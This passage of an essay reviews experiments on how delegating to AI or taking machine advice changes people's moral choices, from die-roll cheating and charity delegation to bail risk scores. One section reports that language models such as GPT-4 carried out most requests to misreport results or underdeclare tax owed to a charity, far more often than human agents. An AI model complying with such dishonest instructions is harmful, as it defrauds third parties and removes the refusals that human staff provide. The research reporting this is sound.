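Even when dictators could neither delegate nor be punished, 35 percent chose the fair split, so fear of punishment can't explain all the fairness in these games. Economists attribute such restraint partly to the discomfort of seeing oneself act wrongly. Among dictators who could delegate but still could not be punished, only 17 percent chose the fair split themselves. Another 17 percent delegated, nearly always with an unfair result. Some of those who delegated may have wanted the money without having to choose the unfair split, but each group had only about 35 dictators, so the difference in fair choices could be due to chance.

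*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) argues that delegating to machines can reduce the moral discomfort of acting dishonestly. People can get a machine to lie without stating the lie, by giving it a goal or some examples to imitate, whereas telling it exactly how to lie requires them to put the lie into words. The researchers tested this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants.

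The first experiment used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die in private and were paid according to the reported results, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting a 6 every time would earn 60. The 597 participants were randomly assigned either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine to report them.

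| Method | What the participant did | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes too high, or always six | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

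These differences are very large for a gain of at most a few dozen cents. The drop in honesty under the rules surprised the researchers. They had expected participants who gave the machine rules to be about as honest as those reporting alone, because telling a machine to report a six whenever they roll a one states the lie as plainly as possible. One possible reason for the drop, which the experiment wasn't designed to test, is that a participant who sets rules decides to lie once instead of ten times.

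There is some evidence that participants who used the vaguer methods were dishonest rather than confused. When a separate group predicted what a machine would learn from each of the three sets of training data, the most common prediction for each set was correct. Changing the labels on the dial to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" made little difference. *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with Köbis and Rahwan, compares the dial to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and then looking away. It calls the resulting freedom "moral wiggle room", an economists' term for ambiguity that lets people act selfishly and still think well of themselves.

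A second experiment, with 801 people, was the same as the first except that those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half of them did, whichever method it came with, although Köbis and colleagues had expected the training data and the dial to attract more users because they make cheating easier to deny. Among those who used the machine, honesty was about as common under each method as in the first experiment. So people cheated more when they happened to get a machine that made cheating easier, but there is little sign that they looked for one.

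*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a public summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, quotes Rahwan on a "convenient moral distance between people and their actions". Bauman and Milgram studied a different distance, the one between people and their victims. Cheating on a die roll harms no visible person, since the money comes from a research budget, so a participant who turned the dial to "maximize profit" had nobody to lose sight of. The die rolls are therefore good evidence that delegation makes people feel less bad about cheating, but not that it weakens their perception of the people affected.

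### Asking a machine and asking a person

The first two experiments compared people who used a machine with people who acted alone, so they cannot show whether a machine tempts people more than a human assistant would. To test that, the researchers needed instructions that both a person and a machine could follow. They asked 390 people to write instructions in plain language for reporting the die rolls, once for a person and once for an AI.

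Participants classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, which is close to the share under the rules and far below the share under the dial. They did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more often than they asked a person to (p = .12). Outside raters judged 40 percent of the instructions dishonest, but also saw no difference between those meant for people and those meant for the AI.

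Much of the dial's effect may therefore come from its vagueness, and a manager can also be vague with human staff, for example by giving a department a savings target and never asking how it is met. Köbis and colleagues argue, however, that people can instruct machines in more ways than they can instruct other people, including some that make cheating much easier to request. They did not test whether people would use a dial the same way to instruct a human.

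The larger difference was in how often agents followed the instructions. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them for complying. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42 percent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 percent for the language model GPT-4. Many people reported the rolls honestly even though it cost them money. They also refused when given instructions written for a machine, so the wording does not explain the difference.

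In a follow-up, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 percent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. A sentence at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly forbade misreporting die rolls reduced compliance most, and a general reminder about honesty and fairness reduced it less. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones may refuse more or less often. But the experiment shows that an organization that replaces staff with software can lose people who might refuse a dishonest order. For example, a clerk whose manager tells her to cut off families on a pretext may refuse because she would feel bad about doing it.

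The researchers then repeated the comparison with a task in which cheating took money from a charity. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their income, on which they owed a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Most of them thought well of the charity. On average, those instructing an AI wanted it to declare 82.9 percent of their income, and those instructing a person wanted 85.0 percent declared (p = .001). If the agents had done exactly as intended, the Red Cross would have received 29.0 cents of every dollar earned by participants who instructed an AI and 29.8 cents of every dollar earned by those who instructed a person.

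People asked for slightly more dishonesty from the AI than from human agents, but outside raters again could not see the difference in the instructions. The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents carried out 26 percent of the requests to cheat fully on the tax, and GPT-4 carried out 61 percent. Köbis and colleagues add that machines could increase cheating even if people asked no more dishonesty of them than of other people, because machines make it so easy to hand over a task that people do it more often.

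After both doing the task themselves and delegating it to a machine, 74 percent of participants in the plain-language and tax studies said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. The researchers suggest making it the default for people to do such tasks themselves, and avoiding ways of instructing machines that let people claim they didn't know what the machine would do.

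### When another person gets less

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), used the Dictator Game, in which an individual bears the loss. Each participant had $10 to divide with a recipient. Participants could involve ChatGPT, which then transferred the money by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35 percent involved ChatGPT even though it made the experiment take much longer.

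Participants who involved ChatGPT gave significantly less. To find out why, Tontrup and Sprigman offered another group an ordinary computer program that followed the same procedure. The comparison is meant to separate the effect of an apparent agent from the effect of distance alone, since both ChatGPT and the program stood between the participant and the recipient. Participants who assigned more responsibility for the transfer to the AI were also more likely to use it.

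Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may already have differed from those who didn't. Prosocial people, who usually share more, were significantly more likely to use it than people who mainly look after themselves. This difference can't explain the result, because on its own it should have made ChatGPT users the more generous group.

People can also delegate decisions by supplying examples for a machine to learn from. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval describe an experiment in which participants' own decisions trained an algorithm that then made moral choices. Participants made selfish decisions more often when the training data came from several people, which reduced each person's influence. A caseworker is in a similar position when her past decisions, along with those of thousands of colleagues,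 train a fraud-detection program. She can tell herself that her own decisions hardly affect what the program does.

In all these games, delegating could help people keep money. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, removed that motive. The 5,639 participants in their two studies chose between two charities. A $5 donation to one would buy a mosquito net to protect a child from malaria, and a $7 donation to the other would provide seven children with vitamin A. The choice did not affect participants' own pay, and the researchers made the chosen donation for about one participant in ten.

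Before choosing, participants could pass the decision on and never learn the result. Some could pass it to another participant and others to an AI they were told nothing more about. The first study took place at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, mostly with students. The second used broader samples in Germany and the United States and made the donation hypothetical for some participants.

| Decision | Passed it to another person | Passed it to an AI |
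|---|---|---|
| First study, real donation | 6.8% | 17.0% |
| Second study, real donation | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| Second study, hypothetical donation | 20.7% | 25.9% |

Surveys usually find that people do not want machines making moral decisions, yet these participants preferred an AI to a stranger. When the donation was real, people became less willing to leave the decision to another person and more willing to leave it to an AI. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people feel they should be the one to decide if a human is going to do it. Using an AI is a different kind of procedure, so handing over the decision can look sensible instead of evasive.

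The reasons participants gave support this. In the first study, 30 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI wrote that it would decide better. Only one of the 27 who delegated to a person wrote this, while 12 of them admitted wanting to hand over responsibility. But the AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it was imitating other people's judgments.

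Hüholt and Szech conclude that people adjust their opinion of AI to suit themselves. On a five-point scale, participants who could delegate to an AI rated its moral ability at 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could only delegate to a person rated AI at 2.47 either way. Because the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, earlier opinions are unlikely to explain the pattern. But the shift is small (d = 0.17), and participants gave their ratings after deciding. Some may have raised their opinion of AI to defend a choice they had already made. That would be equally self-serving, but the higher opinion could not have caused the choice.

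Participants who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, particularly if they had used the AI. As with the cadets and their AI support, the ratings alone do not show whether delegating caused this, because people who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to delegate.

### Blindness to the other person, or relief from guilt

People might let a machine make a harmful choice because they no longer see the person it harms, or because they see that person well and want relief from guilt. The harm can be the same in both cases, but different people should be tempted to delegate. Someone who no longer sees the person harmed has no guilt to escape, and so no reason to wait for ChatGPT to decide. If people delegate to relieve guilt, those who care most about others should delegate most, especially when the choice is real and hard.

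The evidence from Tontrup and Sprigman favors relief, since prosocial participants more often put up with the delay. The charity experiments also support this explanation. In the first study, 9.8 percent of people who found the choice between the charities very easy delegated it, compared with 23.7 percent of those who found it very difficult. In the second, the figures were 16.8 and 41.0 percent. People who didn't care about the children would presumably have found the choice easy. However, this is only a correlation, and some people may have found the choice hard because they knew little about malaria or vitamins.

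Guilt can also fall while empathy stays the same. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (Giroux, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies in which consumers were asked whether they would report an error at a checkout. They were less willing to do so at a self-checkout machine or an AI checkout than with a human cashier. Lower guilt explained the difference, while a loss of empathy and a lower risk of detection did not. But the machine replaced the cashier and took no instructions from the customer, and the studies measured only what people intended to do. They show that guilt can fall without a loss of empathy, as the relief explanation requires, but not that this happens when people delegate.

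Relief should also make people more willing to delegate unpleasant decisions than pleasant ones, but the evidence for this is weak. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to imagine selecting employees for either promotion or dismissal. They could rely on their own forecasts or leave the decision to an algorithm. The share who chose the algorithm was 25 percent for dismissals and 21 percent for promotions. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = .37), although the article's summary describes a "tendency" to delegate dismissals.

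Seeing the algorithm at work had a larger effect. Only 15 percent of participants delegated after a trial run in which it made mistakes, compared with 30 percent of those who had no trial run. Yet its forecasts were slightly more accurate than the participants' own. On this evidence, distrust of the algorithm outweighed any wish to avoid blame. But nobody really lost a job, so participants had little to feel guilty about.

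Hüholt and Szech got a similar result with real money. Some of their students chose which of two donations to destroy instead of which to make. The researchers expected more of these students to delegate, but the rates were almost the same (12.6 percent for destroying a donation and 11.2 percent for making one). Hüholt and Szech also cite a 2024 study by Freisinger and Schneider of a fictional layoff decision, in which participants told interviewers that they delegated to an AI mainly for relief from responsibility. People's stated motives therefore support the relief explanation better than these comparisons of pleasant and unpleasant choices do.

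None of these experiments measured what delegators noticed about the people affected. A researcher could ask delegators afterwards what they remembered about the recipient, or record how long they chose to spend reading about the recipient beforehand. Köbis and colleagues asked many questions about moral emotions in all four of their main studies, but found no clear pattern in the answers. The evidence for relief therefore comes mostly from who delegates and when.

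Delegating may also not change the person at all. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to act for them, assumes that delegating doesn't change how much acting immorally troubles people. Behavior can still change in the model because the AI makes new actions possible. The manager could be as sensitive as ever and still do more harm if a program lets her suspend a thousand claims in the time it used to take to suspend one.

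People who delegate a decision to spare themselves distress can later stop noticing the people it affects. The participants who delegated the donation knew that they would not have to face the choice and would never learn how it turned out. Suppose a caseworker has read too many letters like the one from the hospital and asks for a system that suspends claims automatically. She asks for it because she is well aware of the families, but once she has it, she no longer opens their files. A manager who has never handled a claim could be unaware of the families from the start, with no guilt to escape, and the same system would keep her unaware.

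The two explanations also call for different remedies. If the manager does not see the families, showing her the letter before she instructs the program should make her more careful. If she sees them and wants relief, the letter could give her one more reason to let the program decide. Making her state exactly what the program should do when a child is in hospital would then help more. Participants who had to write out rules for the die rolls were about five times as likely to stay honest as those who only turned a dial.

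## How machine advice changes moral choices

When a program only recommends a suspension, the caseworker still makes the decision, but the advice may change what she decides. It could do this in several ways, and only some of them involve her noticing less about the family.

### Information, pressure, permission and shortcuts

Advice can provide information. The program has compared the mother's claim with thousands of others, so the caseworker may reasonably think fraud is more likely once it recommends a suspension. The advice could even help the caseworker notice more about the family if it came with reasons that mentioned the hospital letter.

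Social pressure, by contrast, may change a caseworker's decision without changing her moral perception. If she suspends a family's payments to avoid being the only person in the office who disagrees, she may still see the family as clearly as before and think the suspension is wrong.

People can also treat advice as permission. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) note in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* that advice to act unethically may let people break a rule for profit and still think of themselves as moral. Like people who delegate to escape guilt, people who need this excuse have usually noticed that what they are doing is morally questionable.

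Finally, the caseworker may use the advice as a shortcut and follow it instead of reading the file. The advice then affects the decision partly by causing the caseworker to see less of the family. Psychologists study a closely related problem called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. They distinguish acting on a wrong output (an error of commission) from overlooking something because the machine did not point it out (an error of omission). A caseworker could easily make an error of omission by missing the hospital letter, since the program flags the payroll mismatch but not the letter.

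Most experiments show that advice changed people's choices but not why. The four explanations predict different patterns. If advice works through social pressure, people should say one thing in public and another in private. If it works by giving permission, it should sway people only toward things they already wanted to do. People who treat advice as information should follow advisers they think are competent, and people who use it as a shortcut should stop looking for evidence themselves.

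### A human majority and a reasoning machine

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after hearing everyone else give it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* adapted his method to moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway railcar from hitting five people.

The 165 participants were divided into four groups. One group answered alone. In another, each participant joined a video call with six accomplices of the researchers, who all gave the same scripted answer. The other two groups heard scripted answers from a synthetic voice they believed was an AI, and for one of these groups the voice added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the script went against what most people find acceptable.

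The researchers measured how far people's answers were from a set of reference answers; a smaller distance meant more conformity. The average distance was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. Adding reasons made a large difference (d = 0.80), while the difference between the AI that gave reasons and the human majority was not significant (d = 0.22, p = .60).

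This evidence is weaker than it seems. With about 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the effects of the reasoning AI and the majority. The article also describes its measure inconsistently. The reference answers come from the people who answered alone, but the article says that the script opposed those answers. If both statements are literally true, a small distance from the reference answers would mean that participants had resisted the advice. The article reports no test of whether any group conformed more than people who heard no advice.

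Participants also spoke their answers aloud and wrote them on a private form, and comparing the two does not depend on the reference answers. With the human majority, 56 percent of spoken answers clearly differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent for the reasoning AI and 0.8 percent for the other AI. Social pressure would be expected to produce such a gap, which appeared only with humans. One participant said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

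The AI that gave reasons may have changed people's minds, as the researchers conclude, but matching answers show only that people meant what they said. Answers matched even more closely in the group whose AI gave no reasons, and the researchers think this group mostly ignored the advice.

In interviews, some participants said the AI had made them think about the victims. One, whose AI gave no reasons, called it a "soulless machine" that disregarded an innocent person's right to live. Another said the AI's reasoning "led me to think as if it were murder". These are isolated remarks, but they show that a machine's advice can make people notice more about a victim, whether they accept the advice or object to it.

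### Advice from a familiar robot

Most people in these experiments have only just met their adviser, but the 62 American military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) had trained with an assistant in a simulated command center for three months. It was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

At the end, the cadets read a war dilemma with five options. These ranged from one in which all the soldiers and no civilians died, about six million deaths, to one in which all the civilians and no soldiers died, about four million. The cadets chose first without advice, then after written advice from their assistant to minimize total deaths, and a third time after advice to minimize civilian deaths.

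After the first piece of advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The share was nearly the same among those advised by the robot (20 of 41) as among those advised by the human (10 of 21), although the groups were too small to rule out a real difference. After the second piece of advice, 28 of those 30 changed again. By the end, 19 cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and one was less so.

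The options already stated how many people would die, so the advice added no facts. It changed how much the cadets cared about total deaths compared with civilian deaths, much as Green and Chen's risk scores seemed to change the weight people gave to risk. The cadets' written explanations changed too. After the first advice, 29 of them mentioned keeping total deaths low, and 20 mentioned protecting civilians. After the second, the numbers were 17 and 35.

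These explanations suggest that advice can change which people a decision maker thinks about, and that humane advice can bring overlooked people back to mind. But the cadets explained their choices after making them, so they may have been looking for a justification. Tossell and colleagues say they can't tell from their results whether the cadets' moral sensitivity changed or the cadets were simply influenced by an adviser they trusted.

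Another problem is that the advice to protect civilians always came last, and most cadets had leaned that way from the beginning. Those who gave in to the first advice may simply have returned to their original choice when they had the chance. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they were asked again.

### Permission to cheat

Participants' choices in the dilemmas did not affect what they earned. Leib and colleagues tested advice when participants could earn more by being dishonest. They used the same kind of die-roll game as Köbis and colleagues. Each of the 1,817 participants rolled once for a payment of between 50 pence and £3, and one in ten received the money.

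Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged them either to be honest or to cheat. Some of the texts were written by people who would earn a bonus if their advice worked. The others came from GPT-J, a language model that the researchers had trained on the human texts. Only some participants knew whether a person or the model had written their advice.

In one experiment, advice to cheat made people less honest, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. The AI's advice had the same effects as human advice, whether or not people were told the source. Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves may have other benefits, but disclosure did not protect people from bad advice in this experiment.

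This pattern fits well with the idea that the advice served as permission. Someone who wants the money can use an excuse to take it, but not a reminder to be honest. If participants had used the advice only as a shortcut, the honest advice should have changed their behavior too. However, it may have had little room to increase honesty, since nearly everyone who reported their own rolls to Köbis and colleagues was honest anyway.

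### Following a robot that guesses

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, report two experiments with a simulated drone. Participants saw eight aerial photographs, each for about two thirds of a second and with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions included pictures of children and of the damage caused by a drone strike.

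The robot contradicted participants half the time, regardless of who was right.

| | 135 students | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants were right about 72 percent of the time in the first experiment, so the robot must have been wrong in roughly that share of disagreements, and participants would have done much better to ignore it. The robot's appearance hardly affected how often people changed their answers. Online participants did so in 68 percent of disagreements with a humanlike robot and in 65 percent with a plain machine that displayed its opinion as text.

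Whether this counts as automation bias depends on what evidence participants had. They could compare the robot's opinion only with their memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second, and nobody told them how often they or the robot were right. People who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, so many seem to have treated its opinion as information. But Holbrook and colleagues collected these ratings after the task, and some participants may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it. The study also had no human adviser for comparison.

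The experiment shows that people will abandon their own judgment of what they saw when a machine contradicts it. It could not test whether machine advice makes people look less carefully, because participants had finished looking before the robot gave its opinion. A caseworker who sees the recommendation before she opens the file could both read the file less carefully and abandon her own judgment of it. Participants also had no particular person to overlook, since the people on the ground appeared only as a check mark or a tilde.

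Participants were less willing to change their answer from "civilians" to "enemies" than from "enemies" to "civilians", so bad advice to kill had somewhat less influence than bad advice to hold fire. Staff in a real office may not resist advice to suspend someone's benefit in the same way, because doing so feels much less serious than firing a missile.

### Selfish and generous advice

The die-roll experiment suggests that harmful advice influences people more than good advice, while the drone experiments suggest the opposite. Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, compares the two kinds of advice in more detail. In one of its four studies, 754 people faced everyday conflicts between helping someone and suiting themselves. Some got no advice, while others got generous or selfish advice that was said to come from either an AI or humans. Those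 who got advice believed it reflected what most people in a survey had chosen.

The table shows how often a typical participant would choose selfishly in a typical dilemma, calculated from Wolff's statistical model.

| Advice | From an AI | From humans |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 30.8% | 26.5% |
| None | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Selfish | 49.5% | 46.5% |

Selfish advice from an AI raised selfish choices by about 12 percentage points, while generous advice from an AI lowered them by 6 or 7 points. With human advice, the two effects were about equal in size. The differences in size between the effects of selfish and generous advice are small enough to be due to chance, but these results show no sign that people resist a machine's selfish advice.

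Wolff concludes that generous advice had more influence because people's choices matched it more often. But some people would have chosen generously without advice, and this comparison counts them as having followed it. A better test would measure how much each kind of advice changed what people would otherwise have done.

The AI's generous advice had the least influence in dilemmas about strangers. When a human gave the advice, the odds that people's choices matched generous advice were about 2.4 times the odds that they matched selfish advice, but when an AI gave it, they were only 1.4 times as high. Wolff had expected AI advice to lose influence in dilemmas about friends and family instead, but no such difference appeared there. The dilemmas about strangers differed from those about friends and family in other ways too, so how close people were to those affected may not explain the result.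 If it does, the finding matters for benefits offices, where caseworkers almost always decide about strangers.

Humane advice did better in Wolff's other studies. One study gave 1,168 people sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm one person to save several, along with milder ones. When an AI advised following a moral rule, the chance that a typical participant would follow the rule rose from 42 to 56 percent, and human advice had almost the same effect. Advice to choose the best overall outcome had no effect. That advice is not simply harmful, because sacrificing one person may save five. The averages also include two non-moral choices, such as whether to take a train or a bus.

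In another study, 356 people made a choice before receiving advice. The table shows how many changed their minds when the advice opposed their choice.

| Advice | From ChatGPT | From a person |
|---|---|---|
| Be generous | 24.5% | 34.6% |
| Be selfish | 10.9% | 10.5% |
| Don't sacrifice anyone | 16.7% | 23.4% |
| Sacrifice one to save more | 7.5% | 10.0% |

Here, advice made a fair number of people more considerate, even after they had decided otherwise. But only people who had first made a selfish choice could switch to a generous one, and they may have been less sure of their choice to begin with. When Wolff tested whether opposing advice unsettled selfish choices more than generous ones, the result was inconclusive (p = .25).

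These results may differ from the die-roll results because people stood to gain or lose different things. Cheating on the die earned real money, so people had a reason to welcome advice that permitted it. In an imagined dilemma, people can follow generous advice and think better of themselves without giving anything up. A caseworker is in between. She earns nothing by suspending a claim, but it may save her time and protect her from an auditor, so she may welcome advice to suspend more than advice to keep paying.

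### Whether people notice the influence

People often seem unaware that advice has influenced them. "A phenomenon of AI-conformity" cites a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues in which people tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice but underestimated its effect on them. In the military study, at most 8 percent of the cadets' explanations resembled "I was just following the advice". The cadets mostly wrote about deaths, duties and innocent civilians.

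These cadets were not necessarily deceiving themselves. If advice persuades someone that civilians should come first, that conviction is the real reason for her next choice, and she may correctly give it as her own reason. To find out whether people misjudge the advice's influence, researchers have to ask them what they would have chosen without it and compare their answers with the choices of people who received none.

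People can also follow a machine without being convinced. In the first drone experiment, participants who changed their answer to agree with the robot rated their confidence at 48 out of 100 afterwards, compared with 49 before. A warning that AI can be wrong might do little for them, since the robot had already told them it could make mistakes.

### What dilemmas leave out

Hypothetical dilemmas make it easy to compare people with and without advice, which is hard to do in a working benefits office. Wolff also wrote the AI and human advice in the same way and changed only the label. This isolates the effect of believing that advice comes from a machine, but it cannot show whether machine-written advice is as persuasive as advice written by people. Leib and colleagues used text from a real language model and found no difference either.

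People may act differently in real cases than in imagined ones, as they did in Hüholt and Szech's charity experiments. Wolff adds that participants answering online may have been distracted or tired, which could have made them more willing to take advice as a shortcut. Wolff thinks that people generally use moral advice to save effort, but the paper is inconsistent about the evidence for this. According to its results section, advice made the hardest dilemmas feel less easy, but according to its discussion, advice made them feel easier.

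Participants who read a dilemma also don't have to notice the morally relevant facts themselves, because the text includes them. In Blum's example, John fails to see that a woman standing on the subway is uncomfortable. A dilemma based on this story would have to mention her discomfort, so every reader would know what John had missed. Advice could still change how much readers cared about her, but it could hardly stop them from noticing her discomfort.

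Researchers could test moral perception by adapting one of Wolff's everyday dilemmas, about a neighbor. They would hide the neighbor's need among other details, as the hospital letter is hidden in the caseworker's file.

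## Evidence from courts, public services and the military

In most of the experiments so far, nobody's liberty, home or income depended on what the participants decided. Judges, child welfare workers, benefits officials and soldiers use similar software on real people, and researchers and official inquiries have examined some of the results. None of this evidence measures empathy directly. Court data show whom a judge detained, and an inquiry can establish that an official never phoned an employer, but neither shows what the judge or official felt. The evidence can show whether people go against a machine's output, for whom they do so, and whether anyone was still in a position to hear from the person affected.

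### Judges who see a risk score

Judges often use very little information even without an algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study of judges who said they weighed many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment, a two-factor rule best described the bail decisions of three quarters of the participants. An algorithmic score therefore doesn't always replace a careful look at the defendant.

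The strongest field evidence comes from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyze in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* At a first hearing, the judge either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signature bond, which costs nothing up front. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment rated each defendant's risk from age and eight or nine facts about criminal history, and a fixed formula turned the ratings into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. The table shows the share of defendants who had to post cash, calculated from the published counts for 1,891 cases.

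| What the tool recommended | Cash bail, judge did not see the tool | Cash bail, judge saw the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the recommendation had a larger effect on which defendants had to pay than on how many did. The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in 70 percent of cases without seeing it and in 75.5 percent after seeing it. In most of the remaining disagreements, the judge was more lenient.

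The researchers could not directly measure whether the judge's decisions improved, because nobody knows what a defendant held on cash bail would have done if released on a signature bond. But recommendations were assigned to cases at random, so the groups with and without them should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released. If fewer offenses follow release in one group, the judge must have required cash from more of the people in that group who would have offended. Using this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's error rate with and without the tool. They also estimated that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash from people who would not have offended.

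Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this and similar studies that judges don't rely on scores too much. If this judge had simply obeyed the tool, the number of mistakes would have risen, and it didn't. But the tool changed the decision in so few cases that a small loss of accuracy would be hard to detect, and even a judge who disagrees with a tool may not have looked closely at the defendant.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 percent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random ones. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a later version of the study found that the judges who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse tended to jail people with an out-of-state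 address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or commit a crime. So the better judges noticed danger that the algorithm had missed. The study counted only misconduct before trial, so judges could get no credit for noticing vulnerability. If a judge released a frightened teenager out of mercy and the teenager then failed to appear, the release would count as a mistake.

### Which defendants judges make exceptions for

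Virginia's sentencing scores, introduced in the early 2000s, leave more room for mercy, since a sentence can reflect more than the risk of another crime. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But judges also departed systematically from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. For example, an earlier version of the paper reports that young defendants received high scores because young people reoffend more often, but judges regularly treated them more leniently than their scores implied.

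A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may see youth as a reason for a second chance, even though it only raises the defendant's risk score. This leniency is some of the best field evidence that people can still notice a morally important fact when they are given a score. But it only partly protected young defendants. The Washington Informer reports that after Virginia adopted the scores, defendants under 23 became four percentage points more likely to be incarcerated and their sentences became 12 percent longer relative to those of older defendants.

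The same freedom leaves room for prejudice. Judges in Virginia also departed from the scores according to race, and Black defendants received longer sentences. In Kentucky, judges rejected recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score, according to slides by the economist Alex Albright. An office therefore can't assume that overrides will go to the people who most deserve them, though neither finding shows what a judge saw in a particular defendant.

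Judges also differ greatly in how closely they follow the tools. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac write that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia did little to reduce incarceration, even though the tools recommended release or a lighter sentence for many defendants. Judges in Virginia seem to have used the scores less over time, whereas one would expect them to use the scores more if they were growing dependent on them.

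### A recommendation as cover for leniency

Evidence from Kentucky gives some support to McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which people follow recommendations to protect themselves. Judges there decided on bail over the phone in a few minutes. A court employee who had interviewed the defendant described the case, and the judge could also hear whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so researchers could study the effect of a recommendation that added almost no new information.

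*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. Nine in ten defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the law judges released only about a third without money bail. Decisions without money bail then rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright used high-risk defendants, about whom the law made no recommendation, as the comparison group. Part of the rise may have come from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which they had been free to ignore. Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases, and that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

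Albright explains the change with a model of blame. If a judge sets money bail, the defendant may end up in jail, and if the judge doesn't, the defendant may commit a crime. Let P(d) be the chance of detention and P(m) the chance of misconduct, and let c(d) and c(m) be what each would cost the judge. The judge sets money bail when

P(d) × c(d) < P(m) × c(m)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping a defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 1, and that release has a 20 percent chance of leading to misconduct, which the judge counts as a loss of 4. The expected loss is 0.5 for money bail and 0.8 for release, so the judge sets bail. If the state recommends release and this halves the judge's blame for a mistake, the expected loss from release falls to 0.4, and the judge releases the same defendant at the same risk of misconduct.

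In this model, judges consider only the risk to their own reputation. A judge could become more lenient without seeing anything new in the defendant, so lenient decisions are as poor a guide to moral perception as harsh ones. Judges may instead have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for rejecting it, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright's data can't separate these motives, but they do show that a recommendation can protect the people affected when it makes the more lenient decision safer for the decision-maker. A fraud flag, by contrast, protects a caseworker from blame only for stopping payments.

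### Child welfare workers and the wrong score

A software error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a test that researchers could not ethically have set up themselves. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the people in the household. If the program predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, the screen labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

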